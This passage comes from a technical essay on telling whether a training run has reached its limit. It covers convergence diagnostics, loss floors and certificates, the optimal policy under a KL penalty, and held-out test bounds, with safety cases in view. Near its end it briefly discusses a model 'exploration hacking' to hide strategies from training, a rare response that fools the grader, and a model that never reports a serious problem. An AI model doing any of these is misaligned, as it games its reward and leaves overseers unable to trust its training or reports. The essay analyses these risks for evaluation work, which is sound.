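Here D₀ is the squared distance from the optimum at the start, μ is the lowest curvature and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The first term shrinks quickly as the effect of the starting point fades. The second does not depend on n, so the parameters end up fluctuating around the optimum at a distance set by the learning rate. A stationarity test is meant to detect when this fluctuation has begun. Even a perfect test would show only that the run had stopped getting closer to the optimum.

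The oldest such test, which Georg Pflug proposed in 1983, takes the inner product of each gradient with the next and averages the results. While the weights are still moving toward the optimum, successive gradients point the same way and the product is positive. Near the optimum, noise pushes the weights away and the next gradient pulls them back, so the product is negative on average. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) proves that the test eventually produces a result.

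Pesme and colleagues proved that the product of consecutive gradients has the right sign on average, but that the test fails even on a quadratic loss. For example, with one weight, a curvature of 1, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a learning rate of 0.01, the run starts wandering within a few hundred steps. The average product is then −0.005, but single products have a standard deviation of about 1, so distinguishing that average from zero takes about 160,000 steps.

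Later tests have erred in both directions. On a synthetic problem in *Dynamic Learning Rate Decay for Stochastic Variational Inference* (2024), a test called SASA never detected that the run had stopped. Its successor, SASA+, cut the learning rate so fast that progress stalled.

In *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li and Xie (2024) proposed a cleaner test, which trains two copies from different starting weights on the same batches and waits for them to merge. They proved that merging tracks the approach to the wandering phase for strongly convex losses. The method also worked well for setting the learning rate of a small ResNet, but the proof does not cover neural networks, where the two copies can settle at different weights. For example, swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but leaves the predictions exactly the same.

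### Lowering the learning rate

If noise and large steps are keeping the loss high, smaller steps should lower it. In the one-weight example, the excess loss while the weight wanders is about ησ²/4, or 0.0025, and halving the learning rate halves it. A developer can therefore test a plateau by cutting the learning rate. If the loss drops, the plateau was not the lowest loss the run could reach.

If the excess loss were exactly proportional to the learning rate, two plateaus would be enough to find the floor. A loss of 3.10 at one learning rate and 3.06 at half that rate would put the floor at 3.02. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues proved only that if the weights have settled into a stable pattern of movement with nonzero gradients, a small enough learning rate will lower the expected loss on the next step. The theorem doesn't cover later steps. In their ImageNet runs, smaller learning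 rates also led to sharper regions with larger gradients, so extrapolating linearly from two plateaus is risky.

Learning rate decay makes the end of a loss curve hard to interpret. Under the common cosine schedule with decay to zero, the last tenth of the steps accounts for only 0.16% of the learning rate summed over the run, so the curve flattens there mainly because the weights have almost stopped moving. A fairer test is to save checkpoints after N and 2N steps at a constant learning rate, decay a copy of each to zero in the same way, and compare the final losses. If the copy from 2N steps has the lower loss, N steps were not enough.

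A large enough cut in the learning rate at least lets a run settle. In some of Cai and colleagues' runs, training left the edge of stability after a large cut and did not return, whereas after smaller cuts it could return. Meterez and colleagues found that the loss landscape also becomes simpler late in training. At various checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a bowl-shaped quadratic and trained on that. Starting halfway through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training budget. Starting at the 90% mark, it did so for 8.4 to 10% of the budget, out of the 10% that remained. A developer could use such a quadratic to estimate how much further the loss can fall in the current valley, but not to tell whether there is a better valley elsewhere.

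### Agreement between runs

Disagreement between seeds gives a lower bound on the gap between training runs and their theoretical limit, but the comparison has to use the runs' predictions rather than their weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that two runs from different starting points should not be expected to have the same long-run averages in weight space, although some properties of the functions they learn can still match.

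Runs that agree may all have the same lasting error, or they may all be on a plateau that they will later leave.

### Plateaus that come before further learning

A loss curve can be flat before training has converged. Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the model has to predict whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd. A model that uses only two of those positions does no better than guessing, because the third bit flips the answer half the time. The loss therefore stays at 1 bit, the value for a coin toss, until the model uses all three.

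Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on such *parity* tasks and saw long plateaus followed by sudden drops. The paper's analysis shows that the networks were making gradual progress during the plateaus, not searching at random. The gradient is slightly different for the secret positions, and training steadily amplifies the difference while the loss barely moves. The number of steps needed grows roughly as a power of the string's length, and the power is higher when there are more secret positions, so no fixed waiting time is long enough for every task.

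*Grokking* is a sudden late improvement on held-out data. Power and colleagues, who named it in 2022, trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic from a fraction of the entries. On one division task, the network learned the training entries within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get the held-out entries right. The training loss in such a run is already near its floor before the late improvement, which therefore closes the estimation gap. A developer who checked only the optimization gap would have stopped the run when the model had memorized its training data but could not yet fill in the held-out entries.

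In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small network learns for addition modulo 113. They then measured how strongly the network used this algorithm during training, and found that the measure improved gradually through the plateau. They could define the measure only because they already knew the algorithm, so a developer waiting for an unknown skill could not define one like it.

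Large language models learn many skills at once, so the average loss can fall smoothly while one skill has plateaued. When the average itself stalls, the curve does not show why. The looped models in *Closing the Loop* stalled because most of their layers received almost no gradient, and more training would probably not have fixed that. A network stalled on a parity task, however, needs only more time. Logging each layer's gradient can distinguish these cases if the fault is that severe. Self-play, as in debate training, adds other kinds of plateau because the opponent also changes.

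### The local learning coefficient

A better diagnostic would use the loss surface around the current weights to distinguish convergence from a temporary plateau. One candidate comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

Take a local minimum and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, approximately as

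V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. For a single weight w and the loss w², the qualifying interval has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴ the width is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. Lower values mean that more directions are flat, and the theory treats such solutions as simpler.

Lau and colleagues (2023) showed how to estimate λ for a neural network. Starting from a checkpoint w*, their method takes a random walk through nearby weights, with a pull back towards w*, and compares losses:

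estimate of λ = nβ · [average loss on the walk − loss at w*],

where n is the number of training examples and β is usually 1/ln n. At a true minimum the walk can find only equal or higher losses, so the estimate is not negative. A clearly negative estimate means that the walk found lower loss nearby and the checkpoint is not at a minimum. This can expose a pause at a saddle point with an easy way down.

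A positive estimate is harder to interpret. The theory defines λ at a local minimum, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest that language-model checkpoints are usually not at one, so the estimate is presumably a rough measure of flatness that depends on the settings of the walk. Tracking it can still be informative. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed it through the training of small transformers and found that periods when it changed coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. If the estimate keeps drifting while the loss is flat, something in the model is probably still changing.

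A steady estimate of the coefficient λ does not show that learning is over. In the Bayesian form of the theory, a region of weights with loss L and coefficient λ has a free energy of about nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, and the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 nats higher than region B but a coefficient lower by 50. With 1,000 examples, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 1 nat relative to A, but its higher coefficient adds 345, so the posterior concentrates in A. With a million examples, the reduction is 1,000 nats and the addition is 691, so the posterior concentrates in B. A's coefficient is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether more data would move the posterior to B. Predicting that switch would also require B's loss and coefficient, which sampling near A does not provide. Ordinary training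 does not sample from the posterior either, so it may stay in A long after the posterior has moved to B.

### What each diagnostic can rule out

| Diagnostic | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Levelled-off loss | Fast improvement at the current settings | Slow improvement, a pause before further learning, a broken training run |
| Gradient norm near zero, measured on a very large batch | A steep way down from the current weights | A saddle point, a poor local minimum, a long gentle slope |
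| Positive stationarity test | On convex losses, steady travel towards the optimum, if the test is reliable | A floor set by the learning rate; on neural networks, a better valley elsewhere |
| Lower learning rate | If the loss drops: that the plateau was the lowest loss within reach | If it does not drop: a better valley elsewhere, or steps too small to make progress |
| Comparison of seeds | If predictions differ: that every run reached the same ideal | If they agree: an error or a plateau that all the runs share |
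| Local learning coefficient | If clearly negative: that the checkpoint is at a local minimum | If positive and steady: a later move to a better region |

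## Bounds on the distance to the best attainable objective

Let f(θ) be the trained model's loss on a fixed set of data, and let f* be the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can reach. The developer can compute f(θ) but not f*, and so cannot compute the gap f(θ) − f* directly. A *certificate* is a computed quantity that is provably at least as large as the gap, so a small certificate proves that the run is near its limit, whereas a diagnostic can only suggest it. Finding another setting of the weights with a lower loss B proves that the gap is at least f(θ) − B. Proving that the gap is at most some amount requires a *floor*, a number that the loss cannot go below at any setting of the weights. Trying out models one at a time never produces a floor.

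### Floors for convex problems

Every convex minimization problem has a partner, the *dual* problem, and each permitted point of the dual gives a floor for the original. The *duality gap* is the value of the current solution minus the current floor. (Games have a duality gap too, which measures distance from equilibrium.)

Suppose the task is to minimize w² subject to w ≥ 1. For any λ ≥ 0, the expression w² + λ(1 − w) is at most w² at every permitted w, because 1 − w ≤ 0 there. Its minimum over all w, λ − λ²/4, is therefore a lower bound on the optimum. With λ = 1.8, the lower bound is 0.99. A candidate w = 1.05 gives w² = 1.1025, which is therefore within 0.1125 of the optimum. This bound can be computed without knowing that the optimum is 1 and the true distance is 0.1025. In well-behaved convex problems, the highest lower bound equals the optimum, so improving w and λ together shrinks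 the bound on the distance towards zero.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so even the highest floor that the same construction gives may be far below f*. Some parts of a network do have a convex equivalent. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) computes a floor for a small two-layer network attached to a frozen model, trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights. In 36 random test problems with only two independent input features, the median relative gap between the floor and the best network found was less than 0.01%. The floor depends on a proof that no additional neuron would help. This proof requires a complete search over the directions a neuron's weights can take, which is easy in two dimensions but probably not in thousands.

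### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

In a valley of known curvature, the size of the slope determines the height above the bottom. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality* extends this to a whole loss surface. A loss satisfies it with a constant μ > 0 if, at every setting of the weights,

f(θ) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(θ)‖² / (2μ).

A developer who knew μ could use any exact gradient measurement to calculate a guaranteed upper bound on how far the loss is above its minimum. The loss need not be convex, but as *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) points out, every stationary point must be a global minimum, because this bound is zero wherever the gradient is zero. For linear regression, μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which the developer can compute.

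For deep networks, μ is rarely known, and often no valid μ exists. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, who named the inequality in their 2016 paper, acknowledge that it cannot hold everywhere for standard networks, because these have stationary points that are not global minima. They also know of no simple way to check whether it holds. The sum of two losses that satisfy the inequality need not satisfy it, so checking the loss on each training example separately would not be enough. Even where the inequality holds, μ can be so close to zero that it is useless in practice.

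Researchers have proved local versions of the inequality for very wide networks. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) shows that, for squared loss and within some distance of a random starting point, μ is set by the smallest eigenvalue of the *tangent kernel*. This matrix has a row and a column for each training example, and its entries record how much a weight change that moves one prediction also moves another. If the network has fewer weights than examples, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, as *Fit without fear* (2021) notes, and there is no bound. A model with a billion weights that trains on a trillion tokens has far too few weights. The 2020 paper also describes an intermediate case, in which the loss surface looks favourable until the loss is small and only then has local minima. A value of μ measured early in such a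 run would be wrong at small losses, where the certificate is needed. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) constructs shallow networks where the inequality fails arbitrarily close to a global minimum, so starting near one does not always help either.

Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, report that the weakest width requirement they know of would require billions of weights even on the small MNIST dataset. They also measured what μ would have to be along the training path of a three-layer recurrent language model, and got values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. With the larger value, a gradient norm of 0.01 certifies only that the loss is within 500 nats of its minimum, and certifying a gap of 10⁻⁶ nats would take a gradient norm below 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. These values of μ are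 not safe to use in a certificate, because Islamov and colleagues had to substitute the final loss for the unknown f*. If the run ended well above the minimum, the true μ is even smaller.

### Searching for better models, and proving the search was thorough

Yeganegi and colleagues test a checkpoint by building complete alternative models of the same architecture, for instance by retraining one layer with the others frozen, and computing the same loss for each. They call each attempt a challenge. An alternative with a lower loss proves that the checkpoint is not optimal.

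Auditing a run with challenges that search for a better model is a good way to refute a claim of convergence. In one experiment, image-denoising networks were trained at several levels of numerical precision. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the challenges found a better model after every run, with a median improvement of 38.5%. In a follow-up with five seeds, training for longer was enough to pass the basic challenges. With 2-bit weights, longer training was enough for only one seed of five, while alternating between training the output layer and training the rest of the network worked for all five. A flat loss curve would not have shown which runs were unfinished and which were stuck. The audit took 0.60 accelerator-hours, compared with 0.54 for the training itself.

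If no challenge finds a better model, the checkpoint may be good or the challenges may be weak. Yeganegi and colleagues prove that weak challenges can mislead, using a network of two neurons, one of which is inactive on every training example. Solving for the best output layer finds a better model infinitely many times, and training reaches it each time. But no challenge activates the inactive neuron, so the loss converges to a value above zero even though a model with zero loss exists.

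A certificate requires a *coverage coefficient* c and a proof that the challenges will always find an improvement of at least c times the gap to the best attainable objective. If the largest improvement found is I, the gap is then at most I/c. For squared loss, c can be computed from the derivatives of the model's outputs.

Their clearest test used a small network trained on handwritten digits. They froze its 65 output features, took 256 fresh examples, and examined only the *head*, the linear layer that turns features into a prediction. For a linear layer with squared loss, linear algebra gives the exact optimum, here a loss of 0.026182, so they could compare each certificate with the true gap. The native set of challenges split the 65 features into eight groups and refitted the weights of one group at a time. Its coverage coefficient was 0.0000194, and its certificate was about 21,000 times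 the true gap. The designed set used twelve combinations of directions, chosen to make the worst-covered direction as well covered as possible. Its coefficient was 0.080, and its certificate was a median of 4.78 times the true gap and at most 6.06 times. Although both sets searched the same models, an improvement of 0.001 would certify a gap of at most 0.012 with the designed set and at most 52 with the native set.

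The result shows that the choice of challenges can make a certificate useful or worthless, but not that anyone can certify a deep network. The certificate concerns only the best head for fixed features, and better features could lower the loss by any amount without changing the certificate. It covers squared loss on 256 fixed examples, not cross-entropy on future inputs. The designed challenges also require inverting the feature matrix, which already gives the exact optimum, so the certificate is unnecessary in this setting.

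A second test used a whole network, an 18-layer image classifier that learned to copy the outputs of a teacher. At five checkpoints, the certificates were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true gap. But the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so the lowest possible loss was known to be zero and the gap was equal to the loss. This version of the certificate can never be smaller than the loss, by construction. The experiment confirms the mathematics on a nonlinear network, but the certificate was less informative than the loss in this case.

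### When the lowest possible loss is known to be zero

When a network learns to solve a differential equation, its loss has a known floor of zero. The network represents a candidate solution. Substituting it into the equation gives a difference between the two sides, called the *residual*, and the loss is the average squared residual. A true solution has a residual of zero, so there is no irreducible loss to estimate.

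A small residual does not automatically mean a small error. Take the equation 0.01u = 0.01, whose solution is u = 1. The guess u = 1.5 has a residual of only 0.005 but an error of 0.5. For the loss to bound the error, someone has to prove an inequality of the form

c · (error)² ≤ (residual)²

with a known constant c > 0. Here c is 0.0001. The equation also determines how to measure the error, for example whether the measure includes errors in the function's slope.

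Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2026), in *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations*, show that a natural choice of residual can be exactly zero for a function that solves a different physical problem, so a small residual need not mean a small error. In their example, a material has sixteen square inclusions, and the conductivity and part of the source term jump at the edges of the squares. Checking the equation point by point away from the edges misses what happens at the edges, including the requirement that the flow out of one region match the flow into the next. Qiu and colleagues fix this by making the network predict the flow as well, in a form that has to match across the edges.

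For nonlinear equations, a bound of this kind usually holds only near the intended solution. For example, if the intended solution of u² = 1 is u = 1, then u = −1 has a residual of zero but an error of 2. So a developer also has to show that the network's answer is close enough to the intended solution for the bound to apply. Qiu and colleagues proved the bound on every bounded set of candidates for two types of equation, and for one of these they derived an error limit that can be computed from the prediction and the problem data alone. For a model of large elastic deformations, they had only a local bound and checked one of its conditions numerically.

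The lowest attainable loss in text prediction is positive but unknown. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more promising because its optimum has a formula.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a *policy*. It writes a response y to a prompt, a grader gives the response a reward r(y), and training shifts the model towards responses with higher rewards. To keep the model from drifting too far, many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the *base policy* π₀, the model as it was before this stage. For a single prompt the objective is

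J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β > 0 is the cost in reward of each nat of divergence. Now define

Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)  and  π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The policy π* multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that π* is optimal, take the logarithm of its definition and solve for the reward:

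r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

Substituting this into J(π) makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the only optimal policy, its value is β ln Z, and any other policy falls short of it by

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves optimality by the same algebra. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives π* by calculus and lists the conditions: the reward must have an upper limit, and the policy must give no probability to responses that the base policy cannot produce. With multiple prompts, both sides of the shortfall identity become averages over prompts, as in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). For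 tasks with many steps, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that the divergence adds up over the steps.

Because this is an equality, a developer who knew ln Z could compute the exact divergence from the optimal policy π*. π* is the best of all policies, including those the network cannot represent, so the shortfall on fresh prompts includes the capacity, estimation and optimization gaps. The identity requires a fixed reward, so in debate training it applies only while the opponent's policy is frozen.

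Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the base policy is right 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is e² = 7.389 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so Z = 0.2 × 7.389 + 0.8 = 2.278. The optimal policy is right with probability 1.478/2.278 = 0.649, and its J is 0.5 × ln 2.278 = 0.4116. If training raises the success rate to 0.5 without changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, the trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.223 nats and its J is 0.3884, so the shortfall is 0.0232. Multiplying β by the trained policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, 0.0464 nats, gives the same shortfall.

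| Policy | Success rate | KL from base (nats) | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.200 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2116 |
| Trained | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.3884 | 0.0232 |
| Best of five base answers | 0.672 | 0.523 | 0.4110 | 0.0006 |
| Trained harder | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.3841 | 0.0275 |
| Optimal | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.4116 | 0 |

The policy that is right 80% of the time is further from the optimum than the one that is right 50% of the time, because it has moved too far from the base policy for the reward it gained. If a safety argument relies on a theorem about π*, extra reward can weaken the argument. Fan also notes that many practical algorithms optimize a substitute for this objective, so a run can converge fully without reaching π*.

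### Estimating log Z

The developer can easily measure J(π) by sampling responses from the trained policy, recording their rewards, and computing the probability of each response under both the trained and base policies. But ln Z is hard to measure because it depends on every response the base policy could generate.

A partial test of optimality doesn't require computing ln Z. It checks whether r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every response, as it must be at the optimum, where it equals β ln Z. For the trained policy in the example, it is 0.542 for correct answers and 0.235 for wrong ones, so the policy is not optimal. Some training methods minimize squared differences of this kind. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that such a loss is zero only at π*, provided that the network can represent π*, the value of Z is exact, and the samples include every response that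 π* could produce. If the samples leave out some of those responses, the loss can also be zero at a policy other than π*.

The simplest estimate of Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the base policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) computes β times the logarithm of this average for every training prompt and trains the policy against it. The average is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm underestimates ln Z on average because the logarithm is concave. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026) shows that the same kind of bias, in the estimated frequency of an answer, is inversely proportional to the number of samples and worst for rare answers. The same effect applies to ln Z. In the example, an estimate from 16 base responses puts the optimal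 value about 0.02 too low on average, which would hide most of the 0.0232 shortfall. This error is dangerous for a safety case because it makes the run look closer to its optimum than it is.

Rare responses with high rewards cause much larger errors. Suppose β is 0.05 and one base response in a million earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. The factor exp(r/β) is about 485 million for the rare response, so Z is about 486, the optimal value is 0.309, and the optimal policy gives the rare response 99.8% of the time. A developer who draws 10,000 base responses has a 99% chance of never seeing it. The estimate of ln Z is then zero, and the base policy looks optimal.

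*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. With far fewer samples the estimate fails, and the transition from failure to success is abrupt on a logarithmic scale. Here the divergence of π* from the base policy is 13.8 nats, so the developer needs about a million samples. In the earlier example it was 0.47 nats, and a handful of samples would be enough. But computing this divergence requires knowing π*, so the developer can use the theorem to explain the failure but not to predict it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) adds that the estimate can be less accurate than this threshold suggests. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the sample weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large weights, so the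 estimate's mean squared error can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, Z depends only on the base policy's success rate, so an upper confidence limit on that rate gives an upper limit on ln Z. If 1,000 base responses include no correct answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.003. With β = 0.05, the optimal value could then be as high as 0.71, whereas the simple estimate is zero. The 2025 paper has an optional step that drops every prompt for which all the sampled answers are wrong. That may be sensible for training, but doing the same when measuring the shortfall would leave out the prompts where the shortfall is least certain.

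*Best-of-n sampling* gives a lower bound on the shortfall. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This procedure is itself a policy, so its value cannot exceed the optimum, β ln Z. In the example with a base success rate of 0.2, the best of five has a value of 0.4110, which proves that the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.0226. The true shortfall is 0.0232. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds how far a softer version, which chooses randomly among the n responses but favours high rewards, can fall below the optimum. Best-of-n cannot show that a shortfall is small, and it misses a one-in-a-million response just as simple averaging does.

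*Importance sampling* draws responses from another policy q that finds good ones more often, and corrects for this by giving each response the weight

w(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

The average weight under q is Z, provided that q can produce every response that counts towards Z. The logarithm of the weight gives limits on both sides:

average of ln w under q = ln Z − KL(q‖π*),

average of ln w under π* = ln Z + KL(π*‖q).

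With the trained policy as q, the first line times β is just J(π). The second line is the useful one, because it supplies the missing upper limit. In the running example, the two averages times β are 0.3884 and 0.4341, so the shortfall is at most 0.0457, about twice its true value. (The developer also has to allow for sampling error in both.)

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) narrows such limits. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many responses at once, token by token, and periodically copies the promising partial responses and discards the others. The "twist" is a learned function that predicts which partial responses will turn out well. Running the procedure normally gives a lower limit on ln Z on average, and running it with an exact sample from the target distribution among the candidates gives an upper limit. Both approach ln Z as the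 number of candidates grows, so a developer can judge the estimate by the distance between them.

The upper limit requires exact samples from π*, the policy that training was supposed to find. The 2024 paper gets them easily in some problems by simulating the data so that the target is a Bayesian posterior, but a reward from a grader usually has no such structure. The developer can instead draw from the base policy and keep each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. This works well in the running example, where it keeps about 31% of responses, but in the one-in-a-million example it keeps only about one in a million. A search that uses less compute than exact sampling can miss the same responses that training missed. If the model is exploration hacking, its own samples would contain no sign of the strategies it avoids.

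### What the shortfall implies about rare acts

Dividing the shortfall by β gives KL(π‖π*), with the model first and the ideal second, the reverse of the order in excess cross-entropy. If a is again the ideal policy's rate of some act and b the model's, the limit on b becomes

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] ≤ KL(π‖π*).

If a is zero, b must be zero too, since otherwise the first term would be infinite. Realistically, a is very small but not zero, because the formula for π* gives some probability to every response that the base policy can write, however low its reward. With an ideal rate of 0.000001 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, b can be as high as about 0.0016, or 1,600 times the ideal rate. This limit is still about six times lower than the limit of nearly 0.01 that the same divergence gives in the cross-entropy order. To keep b below 0.00001, ten times the ideal rate, the divergence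 must be at most 0.000014 nats. With β = 0.05, the developer would have to show that the shortfall is below 0.0000007 units of reward.

A given shortfall is less informative when β is small. The example's shortfall of 0.0232 corresponds to 0.0464 nats because β is 0.5. With β = 0.01, the same shortfall would correspond to 2.3 nats, which is too large to usefully limit how often rare acts occur.

This order of the divergence also penalizes the model only slightly for omitting something the ideal policy does rarely. Suppose the ideal policy reports a serious problem in 1% of its responses and the trained model never does. The divergence can be as low as −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, whereas in the cross-entropy order it would be infinite. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this kind of error, dropping some good responses while repeating others. To detect it, the 2024 paper on sequential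 Monte Carlo recommends estimating KL(π*‖π), which again requires samples from π*.

All of these limits are relative to π*, which depends on the reward. In the one-in-a-million example, the rare response might be a trick that fools the grader into awarding full marks. The optimal policy would then use the trick in 99.8% of its responses, and a certificate of a small shortfall would prove that the trained model uses it nearly as often.

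## Whether there were enough training samples

A certificate computed on a fixed set of examples does not cover the estimation gap, which is the part of the excess loss caused by having too few examples. A developer can judge the size of this gap by testing the model on unseen examples, comparing the run with one that never repeats an example, or computing a theoretical bound from the training data.

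### Tests on held-out data

Take a finished model and m independent held-out examples from the same source as its future inputs, and suppose each example's loss lies in a range of width Δ. Let γ be the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion, 0.05 for 95% confidence. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, with probability at least 1 − γ,

expected loss ≤ held-out average + Δ √(ln(1/γ) / (2m)).

For an error rate, Δ is 1. With 10,000 examples the margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so a margin of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion examples.

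A test with no failures supports a much stronger claim. If the true failure rate is b, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − b)ⁿ, or about e^(−nb). This drops to 5% when nb = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A developer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is why a limit of one in a million requires three million trials. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. These limits assume that every failure is detected. If a checker catches only a tenth of them, a test with no detected failures gives a limit of 30/n.

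The held-out loss minus the training-set loss, called the *generalization gap*, does not isolate the estimation gap. In the bus example, the generalization gap is 0.949 − 0.978 = −0.029 bits, while the estimation gap is 0.031 bits.

### How held-out tests go wrong

Both limits assume that the developer chose the model without looking at the test results. If the developer tests 1,000 checkpoints and keeps the best, a bad one may have passed by luck. To account for this, the developer can split the 5% chance of error among all 1,000, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a one-in-a-million limit from 3 million to 9.9 million. The number of trials needed grows faster when each result influences what the developer tries next. A hundred pass-or-fail results can lead to 2¹⁰⁰ different final models, and covering them all takes 72 million trials.

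Even with a new test set for every attempt, a developer who retrains and retests until a model passes gives unacceptable models many chances. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is about 40%. It is safer to leave some tests unused until every choice has been made. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tuned their language models on validation loss and ran the downstream benchmarks only at the end of the project.

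Dependence between examples is easier to overlook. The words of one document are strongly related, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) counts whole documents as the independent samples. If documents average 1,200 tokens, a test set of 100 million tokens gives a sample size m of only about 83,000 in Hoeffding's inequality.

Contamination occurs when the training data contains test examples or close copies of them. Suppose a model's true loss is 3.0 nats per token, but it has memorized 5% of the test set and has almost no loss there. The measured loss will be about 2.85. That error of 0.15 nats is as large as the gain from many real improvements in training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) split the data by document before training. This prevents the same document from appearing in both sets, but it does not catch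 a web page that someone copied to another site.

### A run that never repeats an example

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed a more direct test of whether data were the limit. They train two copies of a network for the same number of steps, with the same settings. One copy reuses a fixed training set, and the other gets fresh examples at every step. Then, after t steps,

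error(reused) = error(fresh) + [error(reused) − error(fresh)],

with every error measured on test data. The term in brackets, the *bootstrap error*, is the price of reusing samples.

The fresh run needs an enormous dataset, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 and labeled them with an accurate classifier. The reused run trained on 50,000 images 100 times each, and the fresh run trained on five million images once each. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two runs were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

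Both runs were stopped when the one reusing data classified 99% of its training images correctly. After that, the reused run has almost nothing left to learn from its data, while the fresh run keeps improving. A small bootstrap error therefore means that the amount of data was not yet limiting performance at that point in training. It doesn't show that either run was near the best attainable error, because the fresh run was also stopped early.

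The measure of error also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues used *soft error*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They point out that a network that fits its training labels perfectly tends to answer like a random draw from the true probabilities, whereas the fresh run approaches the most likely answer. Suppose buses are late 70% of the time. A forecaster who guesses "late" on a random 70% of days is wrong 42% of the time, while one who gives lateness a probability of 0.7 every day, and so always predicts "late", is wrong 30% of the time. Both have a soft error of 42%, so the bootstrap error can be zero even when the ordinary error rates differ by twelve percentage points.

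*Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) repeated the comparison with 10% label noise and found that the noise hurt both runs, but hurt the run that reused samples more.

Language models learn substantially less from a token of reused text than from a token of fresh text. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a pool of one billion tokens, tuning the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. The best result came after 20 passes, or 20 billion tokens processed. A run on fresh text with the same batch size reached the same loss after six to eight billion tokens. Earlier work had found that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but Min shows that this number depends on the batch size.

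Min also repeated several runs on three separately sampled pools, and the final losses had a standard deviation of at most 0.003 nats. Agreement between pools, like agreement between seeds, does not mean that a billion tokens were enough, and larger pools did give lower losses.

### What a fixed dataset still allows

Whether a dataset is large enough depends on how the developer uses it. Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text, set no limit on compute, and looked for the lowest held-out loss they could get.

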